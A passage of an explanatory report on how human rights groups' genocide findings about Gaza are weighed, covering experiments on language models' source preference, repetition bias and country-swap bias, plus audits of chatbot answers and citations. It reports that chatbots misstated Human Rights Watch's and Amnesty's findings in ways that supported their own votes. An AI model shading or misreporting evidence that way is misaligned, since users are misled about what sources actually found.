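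The groups' interest in the outcome counts against them to some extent. Amnesty called for an arms embargo on Israel in October 2023, more than a year before it published its genocide finding. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch later made submissions to British courts in a case about arms exports to Israel. A judge could reasonably take this advocacy into account when reading their reports and still accept a photograph in them as evidence. Judges can accept or reject the groups' legal conclusions as they would any other argument.

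### What happened and what to call it

An NGO's account of events can be reliable even when its legal description of them is open to challenge. The Ukraine review shows this most clearly, because the same experts examined the same evidence and accepted Amnesty's account of where the soldiers were but not its claim that they had broken the law. A chatbot asked about that episode should be fairly confident about the soldiers' locations, but should attribute the legal claim to Amnesty and include the panel's objection.

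Genocide is harder, because intent is neither a plain event nor just a label, and researchers can only infer it. An answer should therefore say that Amnesty *inferred* genocidal intent, not that it documented it. It could put the findings this way:

Amnesty International investigated 15 Israeli air strikes that killed at least 334 civilians, and found no evidence of a military target at any of the sites. In December 2024 it concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It inferred an intent to destroy Palestinians there as a group from these strikes, the restrictions on aid and officials' statements. Israel rejects Amnesty's conclusion, and legal scholars disagree about whether the evidence proves intent.

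Separating factual findings from the conclusion of genocide protects against two mistakes. One is treating strong evidence that the army demolished thousands of buildings as proof of why it did so. The other is questioning the demolitions because of doubts about the word "genocide". A chatbot that writes "Amnesty claims buildings were destroyed" when satellite images show the ruins is creating false balance.

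## Experiments on which sources language models believe

Experiments on language models usually keep a statement the same, change the source it is attributed to, and check whether the model's answer changes, which it often does. Models tend to favor claims from governments and newspapers over claims from private individuals, but many favor claims repeated in the text they are given even more strongly. These tests are simpler than a judge's assessment of an NGO report, which considers who wrote it, how the research was done and what the writers stood to gain.

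These experiments measure how models treat sources in general and how they treat different countries accused of the same crime. None of them used a human rights group's finding of genocide, so they are only indirect evidence of how much weight models give such a finding in their answers.

### Invented facts from invented sources

Source preference is a model's tendency to accept a statement because of the source it is attributed to. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured it in *Whose Facts Win?* using made-up facts, so the models could not rely on anything learned in training.

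The researchers started with 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities. They changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or a building's capacity, to an equally plausible value, which gave them 7,440 pairs of descriptions that disagree about a single fact. They then attributed the descriptions to four types of invented sources: government bodies (such as the "Civil Registry" of a fictional place), newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts.

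Thirteen open-weight models took the test. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run and study them. Each model saw the two descriptions as tables, followed by a question about the disputed detail with two possible answers, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter, once without sources and once with them, and subtracted:

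source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 when neither description has a source. The researchers then attribute A to a government registry and B to a social media user, and the probability of A rises to 0.70. The source preference is 0.70 − 0.50, or 20 percentage points in favour of the registry. If the probability had fallen to 0.40, the preference would have been 10 points in favour of the social media user. The subtraction removes any existing preference for answer A. The researchers also ran every pair in both orders, because many models favour an answer based on its position.

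All 13 models preferred a fact with a named source to one marked "No source available". Across the models, government ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals last, whether they were private persons or social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. The prompts gave no way to tell which fact was true, but most models still usually picked one when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered".

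The experiment did not include NGOs as a source type, so it can't confirm the guess that a model would treat Amnesty International as an institution and rank it near a newspaper. The government result is also hard to apply to genocide, because a government accused of genocide has an enormous stake in the answer, unlike a civil registry reporting someone's birth date. Schuster and colleagues warn that particular sources can be exceptions to the general ranking. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines.

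A model's answer about which sources it finds credible is an unreliable guide to how it uses them. The researchers also asked the models directly which sources they found credible, and compared the replies with how the models had handled the conflicting facts. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one the model had shown but significantly stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction. A chatbot that tells a user that Amnesty is highly credible may therefore give its findings much less weight than that suggests, or more, when it writes an answer about Gaza.

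### When repetition beats authority

The same researchers then set the most favoured type of source, a government body, against the least favoured, social media users. This time the social media version had extra support, which they presented in different ways:

- Two users each posted the same table. All the models now favoured the social media version, and the average source preference moved by 33.9 points.
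- One user's table appeared twice. Nobody new had confirmed anything, but the average still moved by 30.0 points and the models again favoured the repeated version.
- Two users' names stood above a single table. The average moved by only 6.2 points, and the models stayed with the government.

Two users back the claim in both the first and last arrangements, but the models treated these arrangements differently. They responded mainly to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many people supported it. Instructing the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore "simple repetition" helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

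Schuster and colleagues also propose a fix. They trained a copy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. They used only newspapers and private individuals as sources in training, then tested the copy, with a prompt about credibility, on government bodies and social media users. When a government body contradicted a repeated claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell 79 percent, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The copy kept about 73 percent of the original model's preference for the government over an unsourced claim. The result is promising, but it comes from one small model and exact copies of simple tables.

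Repetition matters for genocide questions because a single NGO report leads to many web pages. A chatbot that searches for Amnesty's finding on Gaza may retrieve the press release, several news stories and an encyclopedia entry. If the effect carries over, the model would lean towards the finding partly because several passages repeat it. The same would happen with an Israeli denial that several news stories quoted, so repetition favours whoever gets the most coverage. The experiment used word-for-word copies, whereas news stories paraphrase, so the effect in a real search may well be weaker.

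### Counting the same evidence twice

A claim that several sources support often deserves more weight, but counting sources that rely on one another as independent is a mistake.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the odds that a claim is true are even, 1 to 1, and that one report supporting it would triple them. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent. If all three rest on the same evidence, the second and third add nothing, and the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75 percent. A model that treats reports based on the same evidence as independent is double counting that evidence.

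Most real cases fall in between. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula for reports with correlated, equally large errors that follow a bell curve: *k* reports with correlation ρ are worth *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. Three reports with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth one and a half independent ones. In the illustration, that would put the odds at roughly 5 to 1, much closer to 3 to 1 than to 27 to 1.

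The Gaza reports share more evidence on some claims than on others. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and B'Tselem all took the number of dead from Gaza's health ministry, so their agreement on it adds very little to the ministry's own count. They drew heavily on UN agencies for evidence on hunger and water, but added their own interviews. The evidence on demolished buildings is more independent, since Amnesty and Human Rights Watch both examined satellite images and soldiers' videos themselves.

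The groups' evidence of intent overlaps a great deal, since it consists largely of the same officials' statements and the same pattern of conduct. When two organizations quote the same speech, it is still one piece of evidence. Each group separately adds its legal judgement, though B'Tselem leaves most of that to others. Genocide Watch's short 2026 report opens with the UN commission's finding, so citing the report after that finding adds almost nothing.

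But the agreement still has some value. Human Rights Watch looked at some of the same evidence and stopped short of finding genocide, so groups could see that evidence and reach different conclusions. Measuring the overlap exactly would require tracing the reports' footnotes to their original sources. Until someone does that, "five human rights groups agree" is a poor summary of how strong the evidence is, although it may be a fair summary of opinion among the groups.

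Newer models can avoid simple double counting when sources are clearly labeled. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* gave models three reports from each of two sources about a yes-or-no fact, in a setup where the ideal conclusion could be calculated exactly. In one set of cases, the errors in each source's three reports were independent, so every report should have counted. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol still matched the answer that uses only each source's first report, in all 744 cases for each model. Counting each source once prevents double counting, but here it discards good evidence. Applied to Gaza, the same rule could discard B'Tselem's own testimony because the report containing it also cites the UN.

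*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found signs that most of the models it tested were sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. But news stories and NGO reports seldom specify which of their facts share an origin, so a model may be unable to detect the overlap and correct for it. In the paper's tests, naming a source also changed how much weight a message received, even when nothing in the text confirmed the attribution. A web page that misattributes a finding to Human Rights Watch could therefore gain some of the group's credibility.

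### Real news outlets with the names swapped

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models treat real sources, which, unlike invented ones, have reputations. Most of the models were small, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano. The researchers collected coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each story. They asked each model to act as a news editor and choose the article that best met journalistic standards.

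The researchers first hid the outlets' names and then showed them, which substantially changed the models' choices. Next they swapped the names without changing the articles, so that a right-leaning article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name. The models' choices shifted with the names. Most models favoured left-leaning or centrist outlets, and they chose right-leaning articles more often when the articles carried such an outlet's name. The smallest models had much weaker preferences.

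A preference for an outlet may be reasonable, because the models had to judge journalistic standards and an outlet's record is some evidence of them. The swaps are more troubling because the name could outweigh the article. Choosing an article to publish is also different from accepting that its claims are true.

Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for each outlet's name near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared there often but ranked low with the models, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high, so frequency of mention alone did not explain which outlets the models preferred. Models also learn something about how people regard a source. Their training data contains both praise for Amnesty and years of accusations that it is biased, and nobody can work out from the amount of text alone which has more influence.

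Telling the models not to favour any particular source barely changed their choices and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. More specific instructions worked better in a separate test, in which models chose between sellers on Amazon. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritize price, it picked the cheapest offer 70 percent of the time, up from 48 percent. This suggests that "report what evidence each group collected" would be a more useful instruction for a chatbot than "do not be biased", though the researchers didn't test this with NGO reports.

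The study covers news outlets, academic publishers and online shops, but no human rights groups. The news outlets are American, European and Chinese, and a few, such as the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, belong to nonprofit organizations.

Models seem to trust sources more within their own field. When choosing papers for a seminar, models picked those labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time if the topic was medicine, but only 19 percent if it was computer vision. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) found something similar with spiritual leaders, whom models rated as credible when they used New Age language and much less so when they used the vocabulary of physics. A model might also give Amnesty more weight on what happened in a bombed street than on how to interpret the Genocide Convention. This is a guess, though it would fit the evidence on NGO reporting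 rather well.

### Political statements and the speaker's expected side

Genocide determinations are more like contested political claims than like birth dates. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Germani and Spitale had four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok 2, judge 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and public health topics. The models' judgments agreed closely when no author was given, but this agreement broke down when the researchers attributed the statements to another AI model or to a person of a given nationality.

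In one example, a statement supporting Taiwan's independence received 85 percent agreement without a source and 0 percent when the researchers attributed it to "a person from China". Germani and Spitale call the wider pattern anti-Chinese bias. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) suggests instead that the model was reacting to a mismatch between the speaker and the opinion. The model's written explanation, which included the claim that a Chinese individual "is expected to align with the Chinese government's position", supports this reading, but such explanations are weak evidence of what produced the score.

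If the mismatch explanation is right, a model would give less weight to statements from unexpected speakers, whereas international judges give more weight to statements against the speaker's own interest. On Gaza, the model might discount B'Tselem's finding because Israelis do not usually accuse Israel of genocide, or the dissent of Amnesty's Israeli section because Amnesty's members usually support its reports. In both cases, the speaker's position makes the statement more informative.

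### The same crime with the countries swapped

A chatbot may describe two conflicts differently even if its answer involves no NGO. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,600 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair describe the same atrocity in the same words but swap the two countries, so that Russia attacks Ukraine in one and Ukraine attacks Russia in the other.

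The scenarios come from 61 templates, six of which concern genocide. The others cover war crimes, crimes against humanity, aggression and violations of maritime law. The researchers asked seven open-weight models to classify the conduct legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker or argue for the victim. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers and scored how much they differed in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility. Each of these five differences counts for up to 3 points, so a pair can score from 0 (equal treatment) to 15.

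Three quarters of the pairs involve countries in conflict or political tension. The rest are controls that use either fictional countries or real ones with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany.

| Model | Countries in conflict or tension | Control countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 |
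| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 |

Every model treated the countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. The last column matters more than the first, because two long answers always differ somewhat. To measure this ordinary variation, the researchers reworded only the opening line of some prompts and kept the countries the same. For countries in conflict or tension, rewording produced an average score of 2.54, compared with 3.78 for swapping the countries, so ordinary variation accounted for about two thirds of the score.

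Some of what remains also comes from factual objections rather than prejudice. In 22 percent of the conflict and tension pairs, Qwen3.5-122B disputed the facts of the scenario for only one of the two countries. In one pair, Qwen3.5-397B accepted that Saudi Arabia had dropped a 2,000-pound bomb on Yemeni civilians, but when the countries were reversed, it objected that Yemeni forces have no such capability. The objection may be true, but two users who ask about the same act still get different answers.

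The clearest example involving the word "genocide" comes from Mistral-Small-3.2, in a scenario where the army of either Armenia or Azerbaijan abducts about 3,500 children from the other country's communities and forces them to fight. The model discussed whether the conduct could be genocide when Azerbaijan was the perpetrator and the children were Armenian, but did not mention genocide when the roles were reversed. The scenario attributes the facts to UN monitors and does not mention any human rights group.

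Abboud and colleagues do not report a separate score for the six genocide templates, so their results cannot show whether models are more or less even-handed about genocide than about other crimes. The Israel-Palestine pair had one of the highest average scores, 4.85, but it was unclear which side the answers favoured. The judging model judged that 102 pairs of answers favoured Israel, 75 favoured Palestine and 82 favoured neither, but asking it in a different way reversed the lean towards Israel. By contrast, the answers clearly favoured Ukraine over Russia and Israel over Iran.

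Using Claude as the judge adds some uncertainty, because two human annotators who scored 50 pairs agreed with each other more than with Claude. But a second judging model ranked the seven models in nearly the same order, and hiding the countries' names from the judges changed the scores only slightly, so the overall comparison looks sound.

If a chatbot uses the word "genocide" for Gaza and avoids it for Xinjiang, the difference may come from the sources it cites, the facts of each case, or what it has learned to associate with each country. An experiment on NGO findings would have to vary the source and the country separately to tell these explanations apart.

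### Whose rights get a plain yes

Most of these experiments used open-weight or small models. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (Javed, Yanni and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading commercial models from 2025 (two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) and a small open model from Mistral. The researchers asked each model 23 questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as whether people from a given country should have the right to own property. They repeated the questions for 205 national and stateless groups, using more than 4,700 prompts per model.

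The researchers assumed that the right answer is always yes. They counted an answer as hedging if it brought in an opposing view without firmly rejecting it, and as non-affirmation if it did not amount to a yes. Two models scored the answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini (itself one of the seven models tested), and an answer counted only if both agreed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6 percent of the groups, GPT-4.1 for 10.7 percent, and the other four commercial models for between 2.4 and 3.9 percent. GPT-4.1 Mini failed at least once to give a clear yes for 11.1 percent of the groups, the highest share among the commercial models. No model hedged about slavery or torture. The question about taking part in elections drew the most hedging, and the question about returning to one's country most often failed to get a clear yes.

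Four of the seven models showed a statistically significant relationship between hedging and the group in question. This result is solid for Gemini 2.5 Pro but much less reliable for some of the others. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, hedged in only six answers, too few for a reliable test across 205 groups. Javed and colleagues also argue that a group's identity matters more than whether it is stateless or in conflict. They compare the factors using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, which is above 0.2 for identity and mostly below 0.1 for the others. But with so many groups, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.21 for identity. Gemini 2.5 Pro's value of 0.31 is well above that, but Claude Opus 4.1's is only 0.23.

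Palestine is the only group on which all six commercial models hedged at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged on five of the 23 questions about Palestine, slightly fewer than for Cuba and Singapore. Three of the seven models hedged about Israel. According to the paper, the numbers for any single group are too small to prove bias against it. Starting the questions with "Given their history" raised the share of groups on which Gemini 2.5 Flash hedged from 2.9 to 21.3 percent. This is relevant to questions about genocide, which nearly always bring in a group's history.

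This measure can't be used directly to grade answers about genocide. If the question is whether everybody has the right not to be tortured, bringing in "the other side" weakens a correct answer. But the International Court of Justice has not decided whether Israel has committed genocide, and an answer to that question is more accurate if it includes Israel's arguments about intent. The measure would suit questions about Srebrenica better, since the Court has ruled that genocide took place there.

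### From invented facts to the word "genocide"

Attributing a claim to Amnesty International probably affects models' answers too. Researchers have found that source names change the answers of both open and commercial models, in tests with invented facts, real news articles and political statements. Double counting is probably also a danger here, since many web pages repeat one another, though the newest models may handle it better than the 13 that *Whose Facts Win?* tested.

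The ranking of sources carries over less easily to deployed chatbots. These experiments don't show whether a leading chatbot would rank Amnesty above or below the Israeli government, the UN commission or a newspaper. The numbers should not be applied to deployed chatbots either. A shift of 30 points comes from models that had to choose between two letters without reasoning first, in English, about equally plausible facts. Deployed chatbots can reason at length, search for more pages and follow their developers' rules on contested topics.

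A model that must give one birth date has to pick a source, but a chatbot asked about genocide in Gaza can report that Amnesty found genocide, that Human Rights Watch used a narrower phrase and that Israel rejects both. Source preference could still affect which finding comes first, how much space each gets, and whether the chatbot writes "found" or "claimed". None of the experiments with invented facts or news articles measured those choices.

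A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could show a current chatbot the same paragraph about Gaza, attributed to different sources such as Amnesty, the Lemkin Institute, a foreign ministry and a UN commission, or to no source, and record how its answer changes. They would need to test a factual claim, such as the number of buildings an army demolished, separately from the legal conclusion. They would also need to repeat the test with Sudan or Myanmar in place of Gaza, and with one, three and five articles that all trace back to a single report.

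## What deployed chatbots say and which sources they link to

Chatbots mention human rights groups when people ask whether Israel has committed genocide in Gaza, and they often get the groups' conclusions wrong. The fullest record of this is the AI Roundtable, a free website where users ask several models the same question and anyone can read the replies. Researchers have also run citation audits, which ask chatbots a fixed set of questions and count the sources they link to. The main audits counted links to state media, not to human rights groups, so they give indirect evidence of how chatbots use the groups' findings.

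### A tie between four models

The startup Opper runs the Roundtable. According to Opper's *Show HN* post, a user types a question, sets the possible answers and picks up to 50 models from a pool of more than 200. Each model first answers alone. The user can add a debate round, in which the models read one another's reasoning and may change their answers. Another model then summarizes the discussion.

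The vote on Opper's *is israel commiting a genocide?* (the user's spelling) ended in a tie, which two rounds of argument did not break. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 voted yes, while xAI's Grok 4.3 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash voted no.

Claude made the most use of human rights groups. It wrote that Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a UN special rapporteur and leading genocide scholars "have concluded genocide is occurring". Amnesty did conclude this, but Human Rights Watch found only "acts of genocide". Claude also left out the UN commission of inquiry's finding of September 2025, which would have supported its claim better than a special rapporteur's opinion. It gave the death toll as "40,000+", but the session must have taken place after GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026 (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026), when the reported toll was already above 70,000. Claude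 was probably answering from training data that covered 2024 better than 2025.

GPT-5.5 named no groups, referring only to rights organizations and scholars who "have concluded or strongly argued" that Israel is committing genocide. This is vaguer than Claude's list but closer to the truth, because "strongly argued" could arguably describe Human Rights Watch's position.

Grok objected that the yes side relied on "selective interpretations from advocacy groups", but it didn't identify the groups or explain what they had left out. Its own case used the Israeli government's arguments about warnings to civilians and aid deliveries without attributing them. Anyone who checks Amnesty's evidence because it is an advocacy group has a similar reason to check evidence from a government defending itself. Grok was right that the ICJ had made no finding of genocide. Both models on the yes side wrote that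 the Court had found the genocide claim "plausible", which is an imprecise description of what the judges held.

Gemini was limited to yes or no and answered no. The reason it gave was that the word "genocide" is premature while the Court has not ruled and experts disagree about intent, which supports an answer of "not yet settled" rather than no.

### Fifteen sessions compared

In 15 Roundtable sessions, AI models were asked whether Israel has committed genocide in Gaza or against Palestinians. Fourteen sessions required a yes or no vote, and one let the models answer in their own words. The table covers each model's final answer and the five human rights groups that matter most for this question. "Overstated" means that the model presented Human Rights Watch (HRW) as having made a full finding of genocide. "Understated" means that it denied or left out HRW's finding of "acts of genocide".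 Sonar Pro is from the search company Perplexity, and Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM are Chinese models.

| Question | Yes | No | What the models wrote about the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *is israel commiting a genocide?* | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude: Amnesty right, HRW overstated |
| *Is Israel committing a genocide in Gaza* | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3, Sonar Pro | Both Claude models: Amnesty and B'Tselem right, HRW overstated. Gemini: B'Tselem right |
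| *Do you think Israel's actions in the conflict in Gaza* | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Sonar Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude: Amnesty right, HRW overstated. Sonar: Amnesty and B'Tselem right |
| *Is Israel's war against Palestine a genocide?* | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 | No group named |
| *Is Isreal committing a genocide on Palestinians* (open answers) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.20 | Claude: Amnesty and B'Tselem right, HRW overstated. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no verdict |
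| *Does Israels conduct in Gaza since October 7th, 2023 constitute a genocide* | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Pro, Kimi K2.5 | Grok 4.20 | Sonar: Amnesty and B'Tselem right. Claude: Amnesty right |
| *are Israeli actions in Gaza genocide?* | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Pro | Claude: Amnesty right, HRW overstated. Sonar: Amnesty and B'Tselem right, HRW overstated |
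| *Is the state of Israel committing genocide in Palestine?* | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Pro | Grok: Amnesty wrong, HRW understated. Sonar: HRW understated |
| *Has Israel been committing genocide in Gaza and the West Bank?* | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonar Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 | Claude and Sonar: HRW right. Grok: names HRW without giving its finding |
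| *What Israel did in Gaza is a genocide* | Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Pro | Grok: Amnesty wrong, HRW understated. Sonar: HRW understated |
| *Is Israel committing genocide?* | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Sonar: HRW right |
| *Is Israel committing genocide in Gaza?* | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonar Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 | No group named |
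| *Is Israel committing a genocide in Gaza?* | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Pro | No group named |
| *Is Israel committing a genocide in Palestine?* | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5 | No group named |
| *Is Israel genociding in gaza* | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 | No group named |

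Across the 14 forced votes, the models voted yes 38 times and no 41 times, but some developers' models were consistent. Grok models voted no all 14 times, although Grok had posted on X in August 2025 that Israel was committing genocide. GPT models voted yes 13 times out of 14, Claude models 12 times out of 14, and Gemini models only twice. Sonar Pro and Kimi K2.5 each voted yes at times and no at others.

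Human rights groups seem to matter less to these answers than one might expect. Only 19 of the 83 final answers name any of the five groups, and no answer mentions Genocide Watch or the Lemkin Institute. The GPT models never named one, though they voted yes almost every time and sometimes referred to human rights organizations in general. Eleven of the 38 yes answers name a group, compared with seven of the 41 no answers. A model can still rely on Amnesty's research without naming Amnesty, since much of its information about destroyed water systems or officials' speeches may come from such reports.

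### What the models got wrong

The models described B'Tselem's finding correctly all seven times they mentioned it, and Amnesty's 10 times out of 12. They were much less accurate about Human Rights Watch's finding. Of the 15 answers that named the group, seven overstated the finding, four understated it, three kept the group's own phrase "acts of genocide", and one didn't give the finding.

Six of the seven overstatements came from Claude models. In the open poll, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that Human Rights Watch, Amnesty, B'Tselem and a UN committee "have all concluded Israel's actions constitute genocide". It correctly dated the Human Rights Watch finding to December 2024, so it evidently had some specific information about the report, but not about the distinction behind the report's wording.

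Grok 4.1 Fast made the opposite and worse mistake. *What Israel did in Gaza is a genocide* quotes it as writing that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty "report war crimes but reject genocide label". Amnesty had used that label for more than a year, and Human Rights Watch had left the question open. In another session, Grok repeated that the two groups "cite war crimes but not genocide".

Both kinds of error supported the model's own vote. Claude overstated Human Rights Watch's certainty when voting yes, and Grok wrongly cited both groups as support for its no vote. The exception was Sonar Pro, which voted no but listed Human Rights Watch among groups that "assert" genocide, and discounted all of them because they are not courts. Debating encourages one-sided use of evidence, so the pattern might be weaker when a user simply asks a question.

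The models were often just as imprecise about the ICJ. Kimi K2.5 wrote that the Court had found a "plausible" risk of genocide. Grok 4.1 Fast told one user that the Court's orders "explicitly reject" South Africa's claim that genocide was occurring, which they do not. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in *Is the state of Israel committing genocide in Palestine?*, where it cited Joan Donoghue's correction of the "plausible genocide" reading.

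Web search can help with facts that models recall incorrectly. In *Is Israel committing a genocide in Gaza?*, Sonar Pro cited search results about the October 2025 ceasefire. Kimi K2.5 called the ceasefire "speculative or hallucinated", apparently because it had no record of it, and Opper's summary then treated the real event as possibly invented. Sonar Pro also gave two of the three answers that reported Human Rights Watch's phrase correctly. But it was inconsistent even with search, and in other sessions it mentioned only the group's findings of war crimes and crimes against humanity.

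### Did the findings change any votes?

The closest thing to a test is a pair of answers from Claude Opus 4.8. In *Is Israel's war against Palestine a genocide?*, which had no debate round, the model voted no and named no human rights group. In *Is Israel committing a genocide in Gaza*, it first answered no, then switched to yes after reading the other models' arguments. It explained that "the weight of authoritative institutional assessment has shifted decisively", and listed the UN commission, Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, B'Tselem, Physicians for Human Rights Israel and the genocide scholars' association.

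The findings may well have influenced that switch, but so might other things. GPT-5.5 had also argued that a final ruling takes too long to be a sensible requirement, and Opper's own summary attributes much of the switch to that argument. A model may also simply move towards the majority view, whatever reasons it gives. Claude Opus 4.8's reasons for changing its answer included a mistaken claim about Human Rights Watch, which it may even have taken from Claude Opus 4.7, whose list of organizations is almost identical.

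Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer to yes in *Does Israels conduct in Gaza since October 7th, 2023 constitute a genocide*. It attributed the change mainly to Kimi K2.5's legal analysis and mentioned "major human rights organizations" only near the end, as further support.

Sonar Pro's answers suggest that a chatbot can find an NGO's page without accepting its conclusion. In *are Israeli actions in Gaza genocide?*, five of the seven search results it listed came from human rights groups, including Amnesty and Human Rights Watch, but it answered no because none of them was a court ruling. In *Do you think Israel's actions in the conflict in Gaza*, it drew on the UN commission and human rights groups and answered yes. It took B'Tselem's conclusion from an Amnesty page, apparently *Israel/OPT* (2025), in which Amnesty International welcomes the Israeli groups' reports as a milestone. Amnesty quoted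 the conclusion correctly, but a reader who followed the link would not find B'Tselem's evidence. A citation audit would count the page as a link to Amnesty and miss B'Tselem.

### Forced votes and loaded questions

A forced yes-or-no vote can produce a conclusion that a model would not give in response to an open question. GPT-5.5 voted yes in all four of its forced votes, but when asked an open question, it wrote that there was a "serious and credible case" for genocide and left the legal finding to the courts. It also correctly described the ICJ's orders as being about plausible rights. Claude Opus 4.7 answered yes in both formats, though its open answer included Israel's position and noted that legal scholars disagree. Gemini 3.1 Pro called one of its no votes "strictly a technical placeholder", so counting that vote as a considered denial of genocide would misrepresent the answer.

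The wording users choose also matters. GPT-5.4 voted yes in nine of 10 sessions. It voted no in the session where the user gave it the flat statement *What Israel did in Gaza is a genocide*, on the grounds that the statement was more certain than the evidence allowed. Some users write questions that are hard to answer fairly. Opper's *Do you support Israel's actions in the Gaza conflict/war/genocide?* offered "I really hate both sides" as a possible answer.

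Opper's headlines are also unreliable. Six sessions tied three to three, but the site headlined each of them "Majority", four times for no and twice for yes.

The 83 answers come from a few models answering nearly the same question again and again, so they are far from a random sample of what people see. Opper sends the questions through its own service without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a consumer chatbot. The answers therefore come from the models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok rather than from those products as most people use them.

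The models in the 15 sessions are also no longer the newest. Oxford e-Research Centre notes from July 2026 describe Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, none of which were included. The newer models may make fewer mistakes about Human Rights Watch, but someone would have to test them to find out, preferably with an open question and without a debate.

### FDD's audit of links

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) is a think tank in Washington that strongly supports Israel and takes a hard line on Iran, China and Qatar. For *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), FDD researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan between 1 October and 12 November 2025. Most questions came in a neutral version and in versions that favoured each side, and all ended with "Cite your sources." The researchers used the ordinary chat pages, opened a new chat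 for every question, and recorded the links in the answers.

Wikipedia was cited most often, 556 times, followed by the US Congress's website and then Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, with 228 citations. FDD's main finding is that "state-aligned propaganda" appeared in 57 percent of responses. Al Jazeera alone appeared 52 percent of the time overall, for 70 percent of the neutral questions on Gaza, and even for 65 percent of the Gaza questions written to favour Israel.

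These percentages probably describe questions rather than individual answers. FDD lists 171 prompts, which would give 513 answers from three chatbots. If 52 percent of those answers had linked to Al Jazeera, there would be at least 267 citations, but FDD counted 228. It seems more likely that FDD counted a question whenever at least one of the three chatbots linked to Al Jazeera. In that case, fewer than 52 percent of the answers linked to it.

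The headline also depends on which sources FDD calls propaganda, a list its regional experts made by hand. They left out the BBC because it is editorially independent, and included Al Jazeera because the Qatari state mostly funds it, members of the ruling family run it, and Qatar restricts its press. Al Jazeera says it is independent, and many journalists and researchers treat it as a serious news organization whose coverage of Qatar needs caution. The list also includes Chinese embassies, the Kremlin and China's constitution, though a chatbot asked about Beijing's position on Taiwan might have good reason to link to a Chinese government page. Readers who disagree with these choices can still use the counts for individual outlets.

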